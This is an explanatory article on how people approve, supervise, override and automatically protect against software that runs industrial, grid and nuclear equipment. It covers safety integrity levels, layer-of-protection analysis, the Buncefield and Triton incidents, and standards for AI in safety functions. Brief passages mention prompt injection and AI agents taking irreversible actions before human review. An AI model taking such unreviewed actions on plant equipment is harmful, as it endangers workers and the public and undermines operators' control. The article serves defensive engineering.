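# Human Oversight of Software That Controls Physical and Operational Infrastructure

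## Software that informs and software that acts

Human oversight of infrastructure software is how people approve, watch, correct or stop programs that run equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers, or that change live computer systems. Most of the physical equipment belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers, sensors and networks that monitor and run physical processes. Power grids, refineries, waterworks, railways and heating systems in large buildings depend on OT. Much OT software is simple and old, but some now uses machine learning. Engineers also increasingly propose adding AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and act through software tools with limited human involvement.

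How strict the rules are depends first on what happens to a program's output. A control application is software whose output changes the state of equipment or of a live operational system, directly or through another program. An informational tool is software whose output changes nothing until a person reads it and acts. As a rough test, if the control room were empty for an hour, only a control application would keep moving the plant's valves.

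The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard description of a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller computes a command from that value and a target, the set point, and sends the command to an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor. People follow the process and change set points on screens known as the human-machine interface (HMI). In a pure monitoring system, the sensors are not connected to the actuators, and a person reads the values and decides what to do. NIST still counts such a system as OT, "albeit with a human in the loop", because its purpose is usually to get somebody to fix something. OT therefore includes both software that informs and software that acts. So does cloud computing, where a program that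 restarts live servers is a control application even though it operates no valve.

### One wrong pump setting

A hypothetical solvent tank is 10 metres high and has a floor area of 30 square metres. The plant draws 20 cubic metres an hour from it, and a pump should refill it at the same rate. Because of a misplaced decimal point, a program computes a refill rate of 200 cubic metres an hour.

In an informational tool, the 200 appears on a screen as a recommended rate. The operator may remember that the pump never runs above 40 and ignore the recommendation. An operator who misses the error still has to type the number into the HMI before the pump speeds up, and a well-configured HMI rejects entries outside a fixed range. In a control application, the program writes 200 directly to the controller. Nobody reads the number beforehand unless the designers made the program wait for approval. The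 controller may still reject the number if an engineer gave it a range limit.

From this point the two cases are the same. The level rises 10 centimetres a minute. Someone may notice the unusual pump speed. At a certain level an alarm sounds, and the operator can stop the pump or close the inlet. If nobody does, a separate high-level switch closes the inlet without anyone's permission. The control application lacks the earlier chances to stop the sequence and keeps only these later ones, when less time is left.

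Software that acts can overwrite an operator's correction. NIST describes supervisory systems that poll field devices at intervals of, for example, 5 or 60 seconds and send new set points as required. If a program on such a cycle has set a pump's rate to 200 and the operator puts it back to 20, the program can write 200 again a minute later. The operator therefore also needs a way to disconnect the program from the pump.

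### Borderline cases

Some tools are harder to classify, such as a program whose recommendations operators nearly always follow. By the definition it is informational, because nothing moves until someone presses a button. But if the operator accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 without looking, a wrong pump rate gets through almost as surely as if the program had set it directly. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report, is called automation bias, and how strong it is in practice is a question for experiments. It seems best to classify the tool as informational and judge the operator's step separately. That step counts as a check only if the operator has the time, information and authority to refuse.

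A tool that writes controller code raises a different problem. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs a local loop. If an engineer asks an AI model to write a PLC program, then reads, tests and loads it, the AI tool has only informed the engineer. But the code may run a pump for years, and the engineer's review may be the last time a person looks at it closely. If the tool can load the code by itself, it is a control application. NIST advises sites to leave the key switches on PLCs in the "Run" position except during programming, which creates a physical obstacle to a tool loading code by itself.

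The maintenance predictor is easier to classify as software that informs. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, give the example of a machine-learning model that reads OT data, has no write access, and recommends when to take equipment out of service. In their fictional business case for a generator, the model should detect failures 30 days ahead, and they name premature replacement as the risk. A missed failure looks more serious, since a crew that trusts the model may put off an inspection. The model becomes software that acts if someone connects it to a scheduling program that shuts the generator down on the predicted date.

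A finer scale for such cases exists in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. The scale runs as follows:

- A1 and A2: the AI is part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible (A1) or not (A2, for example diagnostics).
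- B1 and B2: engineers use the AI only while developing such a system, with the same split.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to step in.
- D: the AI has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have isolated it sufficiently.

A tool that writes code for a safety controller belongs in B, and a maintenance predictor whose missed faults make the safety system intervene more often belongs in C. Because the scale measures closeness to the safety function rather than the power to act, an AI program that runs the pump from outside the safety system could also fall in C, alongside a predictor that cannot operate any equipment.

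### The layers of an industrial site

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, a stack of levels from the equipment up to the office. CISA and ASD's ACSC use it to list where AI is already at work or could be:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of training data, mostly for predictive models |
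| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory systems | HMIs and the control systems for one process or line | Models that pick up early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory systems | Production management and databases of past measurements | Maintenance prediction and recommendations to operators |
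| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of exported OT data, threat detection |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5. In the tank example, the production plan sits at level 4, the operator's screen at level 2, the controller at level 1, and the pump and level sensor at level 0.

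A program at any level can act on the plant if it has a path for sending commands down to the equipment. The small models at level 1 can already be part of a control loop, while a far more capable language model at level 4 may only write summaries. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a level 4 device cannot communicate directly with levels 2, 1 or 0. A stricter option is a unidirectional gateway, which lets data through in one direction only. If that direction is out of the plant, a language model in the office can inform people about the plant but cannot operate it, whatever instructions it receives. NIST has begun to revise the guide, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) includes AI and machine learning among the technologies for which NIST proposes new or expanded guidance.

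### Why the rules are stricter for software that acts

The most obvious reason for stricter oversight of software that acts is that it can cause physical harm. In NIST's comparison, ordinary information technology manages data, and its major risk is a delay to business. Operational technology controls the physical world, and its major risks include the loss of life, equipment or production. But many control applications cannot seriously hurt anyone. An error in one might only make an office two degrees too warm. The risk of physical harm is therefore a reason for strict rules on critical actions, meaning those that could cause serious harm or are hard to reverse, but it is little reason to require a signature for every change of set point.

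Some actions also cannot be undone, such as letting solvent overflow the tank. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) raises this point about AI agents, which repeatedly observe, reason, act and update their memory. When a model gives a single answer, a reader can discard it if it is bad. An agent's errors can accumulate from one round to the next, and it may take an irreversible action before anyone has reviewed the earlier rounds. Still, many control actions are easy to undo, including the pump setting if someone catches it early. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If software needs permission to close a valve, the tank may overflow before anyone grants it.

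A failure in one system can spread to others connected to it. NIST gives an example in which a microwave link that a power company uses for monitoring and control fails, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes cascading failures across the grid. Refineries, water treatment and pipelines that need electricity may then fail too. A control application at a well-connected point could start such a chain with one command. But the failures spread through physical connections, so a human mistake or a storm could have the same effect. The concern applies much less to an isolated solvent tank inside a retaining wall.

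A program also has data on only part of the plant, because it works from the measurements that engineers have connected to it. These may not include the contractor standing beside the tank or the valve that someone closed by hand for a repair. Even replacing a sensor can make the inputs differ from a model's training data, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists as an example of "data drift". These gaps are a weaker argument for human control when the operator relies on the same sensors, as operators often do. The same text describes a driver who does not know about black ice on the road and takes over from an automated car because its careful driving seems to make no sense. A person adds most when they have a separate source of information, and CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

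Finally, an intruder who takes over the software can do whatever the software can do. An intruder in a read-only predictor can copy data and falsify recommendations, while one in a program with write access to the pump can run the pump. AI adds new ways to take over software, such as prompt injection, in which text planted in a model's input works as an instruction. The usual defense is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. However, NIST cautions that strict access control should not hamper operators at their own controls, which matters most in an emergency. Even read access carries risk, because a central store of operating data can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack on the process, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out.

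### Wrong information can also kill

A wrong reading can kill as surely as a wrong command. NIST's list of possible incidents includes inaccurate information sent to operators, either to disguise unauthorized changes or to provoke harmful actions. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) recounts the accident at the Buncefield oil depot in Britain. A level sensor failed, so the high-level alarm never reached the operator. An independent switch that should have shut off the inflow also failed. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion cost millions of pounds.

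Software that informs differs from software that acts in how many separate things must go wrong before harm occurs, not in how severe the harm can be. A person with a second gauge can reject a wrong number on a screen, but a direct command gets that check only if a designer built one in. Where the person has no second source, an informational tool should be subject to rules about as strict as those for a control application.

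*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers alarms that a site relies on to protect against major accidents. It treats the alarm, its sensor, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to respond as a single function. If that function reduces the risk by a factor of more than 10, HSE classes it as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shutdown, even though the alarm itself only informs the operator.

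### Approval, supervision, override and automatic protection

Approval before the action, also called a human in the loop, means that the program proposes an action and waits. If nobody answers, it does not act. The person who answers needs approval authority, the recognised right to permit, refuse or order that action. A confirmation button that any logged-in user can click does not ensure that the person has this authority.

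With a human on the loop, the program acts while a person watches and can intervene. If nobody intervenes, the action goes ahead. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Override is the power to reverse, replace or stop what the system is doing. Without it, a supervisor can only watch. An operator who approves the system's actions needs it too, because someone who approved the 200 by mistake has to be able to take it back.

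Automatic protection works with nobody present. When a process crosses a limit, a safety system brings it to a safe state, for example by closing a valve or shutting down a reactor. This equipment is separate from normal control and has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. Engineers often keep it independent so that a failure of the control system does not disable it. Akintoye and Harrow give the usual order of protective layers as normal control, then the alarm and the operator, then the safety system.

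Engineers can build similar protection around AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes a simpler back-up without AI that can take over, a supervising function that keeps the AI within a safe range of actions, and, where neither is available, several AI components whose outputs the system compares or combines. A limit of 40 on the pump rate is a supervising function, and it would have blocked the rate of 200 even if no one had noticed it.

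One reason to keep a person in the chain is that people can diagnose a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown, according to *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026), a paper from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute. However, the Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a human in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk to a suitable level and can add risks. Both points seem right, and which matters more in a given plant depends a good deal on time.

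### The timing condition

A person can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < process safety time

where the process safety time is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing is done. To estimate it, Akintoye and Harrow take the value at which the hazard occurs, subtract the value at which the alarm sounds, and divide by the rate of change. Their formula starts the clock at the alarm. The definition starts it at the fault, so any minutes between the fault and the alarm have to go under "time to notice".

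Suppose the level in the invented tank is 6 metres when the wrong setting takes effect. The pump delivers 180 cubic metres an hour more than the plant draws, so the level rises 10 centimetres a minute and the tank overflows after 40 minutes. An alarm set at 7 metres sounds at minute 10. The operator takes 2 minutes to notice it, 8 to find the cause and decide what to do, and 10 to walk out and close a valve by hand, so the valve is closed at minute 30, 10 minutes before the tank would overflow. If the alarm is set at 9 metres instead, it sounds at minute 30. Working at the same speed, the operator closes the valve at minute 50, when the tank has been overflowing for 10 minutes.

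The operator has 30 minutes from the alarm in the first arrangement and 10 in the second. EEMUA 191, an industry guideline that Akintoye and Harrow cite, recommends a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for the response to a safety alarm. Real equipment often allows less time. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults around one distillation column in a para-xylene plant: rising pressure, an overheating compressor and a falling liquid level. All three left the operator well under the recommended minimum time, and the engineers concluded that an alarm would not be an effective protective layer for any of them.

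In a hypothetical electrical fault, a short circuit knocks out one line, its neighbours overload and disconnect in turn, and a whole region loses power within 4 seconds. An operator who needs 3 seconds to notice the fault, 20 to decide what to do and 2 to click would respond after 25 seconds, and neither training nor a clearer screen would make that fast enough. The response has to come from equipment such as a protective relay, which can act without instructions from the control centre.

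The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was similarly fast. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, puts the first major loss of generation, 355 megawatts at Granada, at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Spanish operators switched shunt reactors, devices that help hold voltage down, by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. This was one of many interacting factors to which ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to save the rest of the grid, activated in both countries but could not stop a collapse driven by excess voltage. An automatic response has to suit the fault as well as be fast. The first significant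 voltage swings had come at 10:30, so there were about two hours in which human decisions might have made a difference.

The condition also affects which actions should need approval. Software can wait all night for permission to raise the pump rate with little lost production, but waiting for permission to close the inlet of a rising tank uses up the 40 minutes. Requiring approval is therefore most useful for actions that could cause a problem, and it can be harmful for actions that stop one. When only seconds are available, people make the decision beforehand. Engineers choose the limit at which a relay opens or a valve closes, and someone with the authority to do so accepts it.

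## Chemical and oil plants: safety systems that act without approval

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic safety systems that can shut down a process without anyone's approval. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out how companies should build and manage these systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that use electrical or programmable equipment, and manufacturers of such equipment mostly follow it. IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to the process industries and is aimed mainly at the companies that design and run plants.

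Both standards separate the safety system from normal control, so that one fault does not both overfill a tank and disable the automatic shutdown, or trip. A safety function reaches or maintains a safe state when one specific hazardous event threatens, for example "if the level reaches 9.5 metres, close the inlet valve". The sensor, logic and valve that carry this out form a safety instrumented system. Engineers usually design it so that losing power or signal also closes the valve.

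Plants also keep safety systems separate from the normal control system because operators often move its set points and engineers often retune its loops. IEC 61511 therefore lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from any protection that runs in the normal control system.

A false sensor reading will trip a healthy plant if the trip relies on a single sensor. A common remedy is to install three sensors and trip when any two show a dangerous level, so one false reading doesn't stop the plant. This gives some of the protection against false alarms that a person would otherwise provide, without the delay. If each sensor has a 5% chance of missing a high level, and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss it is about 0.7%.

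### Safety integrity levels

A trip may do nothing for years, so it can be broken without anyone noticing. Engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when the process needs it. For functions that a process calls on no more than once a year, the standards divide these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
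|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Functions used more often or continuously have separate bands, measured in dangerous failures per hour. SIL 4 is rare in the process industries. A level applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve, so a function with an excellent controller does not reach SIL 3 if its valve sticks.

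The probability of failure on demand depends heavily on how often the device is tested. For a single device with a rate λ of hidden dangerous failures and a time T between tests, the average probability is roughly λT/2, because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. Suppose a high-level switch has 0.02 such failures a year. The probability is 0.01 if the switch is tested every year and 0.05 if it is tested every five years.

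This formula covers hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but not design mistakes, such as a wrong limit in the program, which are present every time the system is called on to act. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, functional safety focused more on these systematic failures as software took over more of the work. The standards deal with them mainly by prescribing how people specify, review and test the system, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

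### A calculation for tank overfill

Engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to find out which integrity level a trip needs. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. The method spread in British fuel storage after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* reports that the official investigation board asked industry to use commonly agreed methods to assess the required integrity levels, and that a joint task group of industry and regulators suggested LOPA.

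The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not describe a real plant. Something starts to overfill a tank 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm with a probability of 0.1, and the automatic trip fails with a probability of 0.01:

0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

The company's target is at most one overfill in 10,000 years (0.0001 a year), which the design just meets. The operator's 0.1 is about the lowest failure probability a company can claim for an ordinary alarm before HSE's guidance classes the alarm as a safety instrumented system.

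Now suppose that the controller and the alarm share one level sensor, and that the event that starts the overfill is this sensor sticking at a low reading. The controller keeps filling the tank, and the alarm never sounds. The operator may be alert and well trained but has nothing to respond to, so the credit for the operator disappears:

0.1 a year × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

The risk is ten times the target. If the sensor causes only half of the initiating events and something else, such as a wrong pump setting, causes the rest, the total is 0.00055 a year, still more than five times the target. If the trip also relies on the same sensor, a stuck reading defeats every layer, and the tank overflows once in ten years.

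The company could give the alarm its own sensor, which would make the first calculation valid again, or improve the trip until it fails only once in 1,000 demands. The separate sensor will often be cheaper, and it gives the operator evidence that something is wrong. Adding a second operator would not help, because both would be looking at the same wrong number.

### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire had almost exactly this weakness. The COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate major accident hazards in England and Wales, published the official account of the underlying causes, *Buncefield*. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck, so the reading on the control room screen stopped rising while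 the tank kept filling.

The tank's three high-level alarms all relied on this gauge, and its reading stayed below their limits, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it failed too. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. The fire alarm went off at 06:01, and the vapour exploded almost immediately, probably ignited by a spark from the firewater pump. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

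The supervisors had enough time to act but lacked information. The tank took about two and a half hours to overflow after the gauge stuck, while the recommended minimum time for responding to a safety alarm is up to 30 minutes. One screen served a number of tanks and could fully display only one at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack with four others. On two of the three pipelines, including the one filling Tank 912, the supervisors had no independent display of the flow rate or of whether the line was running. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in that line rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Anyone still using the old figure would have overestimated the time left by almost two-thirds.

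The supervisors also had little power to stop the flow into the tank they were responsible for. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. They could not directly shut down either of the two pipelines in an emergency, and had to telephone another terminal or rely on a high-level switch or a manual call point at the neighbouring site.

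The high-level switch failed because its test lever was not padlocked in the working position. The supplier had not explained that the switch needed the padlock to work, and the contractor's staff seem to have thought it was only meant to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. The periodic tests therefore left the switch effectively inoperable. The formula above, in which more frequent testing makes a trip more reliable, assumes that each test leaves the device in working order.

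The gauge had already stuck 14 times since 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and often nobody logged the fault. The operations manager did not know how often it failed. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. The depot did not have a later version of that system, which could raise an alarm when a reading stayed the same during filling and might have exposed the stuck gauge in time.

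In terms of the LOPA example, Buncefield's paperwork showed two working layers, but each had a probability of failure close to 1. Five companies were convicted, with combined fines and costs of almost £10 million, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

### Who may bypass, change or restart

A safety function acts without approval, but people sometimes need to disable it, for example to test a sensor without shutting the plant down. Very few people may do this, whereas nearly anyone on a site may press an emergency stop. IEC 61511 also calls for a manual means, independent of the safety controller, of operating the final valves or switches, unless otherwise stated in the system's specification.

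Bypassing a safety function means temporarily blocking it. Under IEC 61511, a plant may keep running with a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that substitute measures, such as a person at the tank with a radio watching an independent gauge, reduce the risk enough. A key lock or password must protect the bypass switch. Approval rules vary by site, but typically a technician requests the bypass, the shift supervisor approves it for a few hours, and a senior manager, advised by a safety engineer, decides on longer ones. A permit to work records what is out of service, why, what replaces it, who approved it and when it expires. When the bypass ends, someone must sign that the function is back in service.

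The LOPA example shows why permits have a time limit. With the trip bypassed and no substitute, the overfill rate rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 a year, a hundred times the target. Eight hours at that rate uses up about 9% of one year's permitted risk, and three months uses up 25 years' worth. Something like the longer case happened at Buncefield. People there knew by the first week of April 2004 that the switch on Tank 912 was not working, and the tank stayed in use until a new switch arrived on 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. These were in effect bypasses, but without a proper fault log, nobody had to approve them or set an end date.

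A change to a trip limit lasts longer than a bypass and usually needs more signatures. Operators may adjust set points within a range, and perhaps some advisory alarms, but a trip limit is part of the safety design. IEC 61511 requires authorisation before anyone modifies the safety system, an analysis of how the change affects safety, and new tests afterwards. The operators' screen must not be able to change the safety program. Under the general procedure, called management of change, an engineer describes the proposed change and the reason for it, specialists check the consequences, a named person approves it, and the site updates its drawings, procedures and training.

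Both of these protections were deficient at Buncefield. All control room staff could change any parameter of the gauging system, including the alarm settings, although the COMAH Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident. The lack of management of change probably mattered more. When the contractor replaced the high-level switches in 2004, there should have been a formal review of how the new model differed and whether the test procedure had to change. Checking the test procedure properly might well have revealed why the padlock mattered.

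People also decide when to restart after a trip. Under IEC 61511, the safety system holds the process in its safe state until someone resets it, unless specified otherwise. Good practice is to find out why the trip happened, confirm that the process is within its limits, and remove any bypasses before resetting the system and starting the pump. Waiting for approval to restart reduces production but does little harm, whereas start-ups can be dangerous. The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while operators were starting up a unit.

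### Triton, 2017

Permits and signatures control people who follow the rules. In 2017, intruders used malicious software now known as Triton or Trisis to gain access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Triconex units made by Schneider Electric, and their only function was to shut the plant down when a limit was crossed. The intruders had reached an engineering workstation that could reprogram them. Twice, the intruders' software caused a fault that sent the controllers to their safe state and shut the plant down. The investigation after the second shutdown uncovered the intrusion.

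No one was hurt. The security company FireEye, which published the first detailed account in December 2017, judged that the intruders had probably shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute.

Triton, the first publicly known malicious software built to interfere with safety controllers, exposed a gap in how safety integrity is calculated. A probability of failure of 0.01 covers hardware faults under an assumed test routine and does not account for deliberate sabotage. An intruder who controls the safety system can raise that probability to 1. If the intruder can also reach normal control, they can create the emergency the trip was meant to stop. The layers in the LOPA example are then no longer independent, much as when they share a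 sensor, and the intruder can choose when they fail.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required a security risk assessment of the safety system, and IEC 62443, the main standard for industrial security, calls for a separate zone for safety equipment. The threat behind these precautions was theoretical until Triton. The attack also showed why physical barriers are useful. The plant's Triconex controllers had a key switch that restricts reprogramming, but it had been left in the programming position. A mechanical relief valve adds further protection because it contains no software that an intruder could change.

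This seems to imply that control software, including AI agents, should have write access to safety systems much more rarely than to normal controls. A program that can change a set point can create conditions that require a trip, and if it can also change the trip, it can cause the accident that the trip would have prevented.

### What a learned component may do

Engineers would sometimes like to use machine learning in the safety function itself, for instance to recognise a person near a machine or a leak in a camera image, where no simple limit will do. The mature functional safety standards do not cover this, and some forbid it outright. The most developed published guidance for industry in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report whose scale of usage levels from A1 to D appeared in the previous section. The report combines that scale with three classes of technology:

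- Class I: engineers can develop and review the component under existing safety standards. A simple linear function with parameters set by hand is a typical case.
- Class II: existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify additional methods that cover the rest.
- Class III: existing standards do not fit, and no known methods fill the gap.

A neural network's software libraries may be in Class I while the trained model is in Class II or III. At usage levels A1 to C, a Class I component can follow existing standards and a Class II component must meet additional requirements, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text gives no known way to reduce the risk of a Class III component enough. At level D, where engineers have isolated the AI from the safety function, existing risk reduction methods are sufficient for any class. The component may keep learning while in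 use only at this level. The guidance therefore does not rule out a learned component that makes an automatic safety decision, but the model must be fixed after training, and someone must show that it has the properties needed for safety.

It is hard to show that a software component is reliable enough for a safety system. One option is to test it on many realistic demands. If it handles about 300 independent demands without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its probability of failure on demand is below 0.01, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Testing on this scale is manageable for a camera that looks for people, but the results are valid only if the tests resemble the conditions the plant will meet, including a new sensor or an unusual winter. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*,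 calls statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial and argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings nobody can analyse.

Ladkin also points out that TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements, although courts may still treat it as a sign of good professional practice. He further argues that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that other software queries for, say, a prediction, so its reasoning does not carry over to adaptive control, in which a neural network inside a feedback loop helps generate commands for the actuators. NASA flew aircraft with such controllers from the 1990s on. Ladkin's criticism of the architecture in TR 5469 seems fair, but it weakens the usage levels less, because they would keep a controller that learns during operation out of the safety function anyway.

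The easiest way to add AI is to have it advise operators and leave the automatic shutdown unchanged. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, propose this for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. One model estimates the rate of a leak from early sensor readings. A second forecasts how the gas will spread and shows operators a map with confidence bounds, so that they can act before the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. If it does reach that concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown starts automatically, whatever the AI has predicted. The researchers tested the models on measurements from a laboratory channel because they knew of no open dataset from a ship's tank room.

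Flehmig and colleagues place this AI at level D, but level C looks closer. TR 5469 gives a change in how often the safety system has to act as an example of C, and one purpose of the forecasts is to make emergency shutdowns less frequent. At level C, a Class III model would have no accepted route and could not learn during operation. The AI and the shutdown use the same hydrogen readings in this design. If the sensors read low, the forecast will be too optimistic and the shutdown may come too late, so the operator's response to the forecast should not count in a LOPA as an independent layer against that fault. The shutdown still protects against errors in the AI itself.

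ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is in development. It is a technical specification, which can contain requirements, unlike a technical report. The listing by DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI, and AI tools that help to develop safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, the document also considers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Slides in ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which would be relevant to AI models that write code for safety controllers.

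None of this was in force by October 2026, when Flehmig and colleagues described TS 22440 as a committee draft and found no existing standard on the subject. Serbia's standards institute listed the comment period for Part 3, which gives examples, as having closed on 11 April. The consultancy Reynolds & Moore warned in its June notice for a webinar, *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), that the content could still change.

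Until the specification is final, a company that puts a learned component into a trip has to build most of the safety case itself. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that anyone defending such a choice today would have to explain why they took the risk. Kindermann adds that if an accident happens that AI would have prevented, companies may one day have to explain why they didn't use it.

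## Nuclear power plants: licensed operators and automatic shutdown

Federal regulations determine who may operate the controls of a US nuclear power plant, whereas a chemical company largely decides this for itself. Section 50.54 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets conditions that apply to every plant's licence, and Part 55, *Operators' Licenses*, covers the operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces both.

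### Who may operate the controls

Part 55 defines controls narrowly, as equipment that directly affects a reactor's power level or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away. For a running power reactor, the main assignments of authority are:

| Matter | Who has the authority or duty |
|---|---|
| Handling the controls | Only a licensed operator or senior operator, or a trainee whom one of them directs in person |
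| Using other equipment that may affect reactivity or power | Anyone, but only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed person at the controls |
| Being present | A senior operator in the control room at all times, plus a second licensed person at the controls |
| Directing the operators | Senior operators whom the company has designated |
| Approving an emergency departure from the licence | At least a senior operator, before the action |

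The consent rule applies to equipment well outside the control room. In a common type of reactor, a technician can raise the power by opening a steam valve, because drawing off more steam cools the water in the core. The technician does not need a reactor licence, but must get consent from someone who holds one.

A plant with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site for each shift while the reactor is running. When it is shut down for refuelling, one of each is enough. The NRC set these minimums in a rule published in July 1983, according to its *Task HF1*.

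An operator's licence belongs to one person and covers only the plant and controls it names. An applicant must pass a written examination and an operating test, which is usually taken partly on a simulator that copies the plant's control room. Before that, the applicant must have made at least five significant control changes on the plant or the simulator. Applicants for a senior operator's licence also answer questions on the plant's legal limits and on choosing the right procedure in an emergency.

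The licence expires after six years, or earlier if the holder leaves the company. Holders have a medical examination every two years and an operating test every year. They must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking the controls again. Operators who stop practising therefore lose their authority to approve actions, a stricter rule than most companies apply to people who approve actions in software.

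### Departing from the licence in an emergency

A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the company may run it. Because no one can foresee every accident, section 50.54(x) lets the company take reasonable action that breaks these limits if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate action within the rules is "immediately apparent". The decision is judged by what the crew could see at the time, so it is not wrong just because an engineer later finds an alternative within the rules.

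A senior operator must first approve the departure. The company does not need the NRC's permission, but it must report the departure within an hour. In *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, the NRC explains that a senior operator is the lowest rank that may approve it, and that someone with greater authority may decide instead. This ensures that a qualified person is always close enough to decide, so the night shift does not have to wait for a plant manager.

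### What happens without permission

The first response to a serious fault is automatic. One of the General Design Criteria, the minimum design requirements for water-cooled plants in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a protection system that starts the necessary equipment automatically when it senses an accident. Several independent channels measure quantities such as pressure and neutron flux. If enough channels measure values beyond their limits, the system cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods. In many designs the rods then fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. Operators can also trigger this shutdown by hand.

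Shutting down a reactor is not enough to make it safe, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. In a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat output, this heat falls from about 180 megawatts just after shutdown (6% of full power) to around 30 megawatts a few hours later (1%). The protection system therefore also starts emergency cooling when it detects a loss of water or pressure. Under an engineering standard that NRC rules incorporate, a protective action must run to completion once it has started, and an operator must take a deliberate step to return the equipment to normal.

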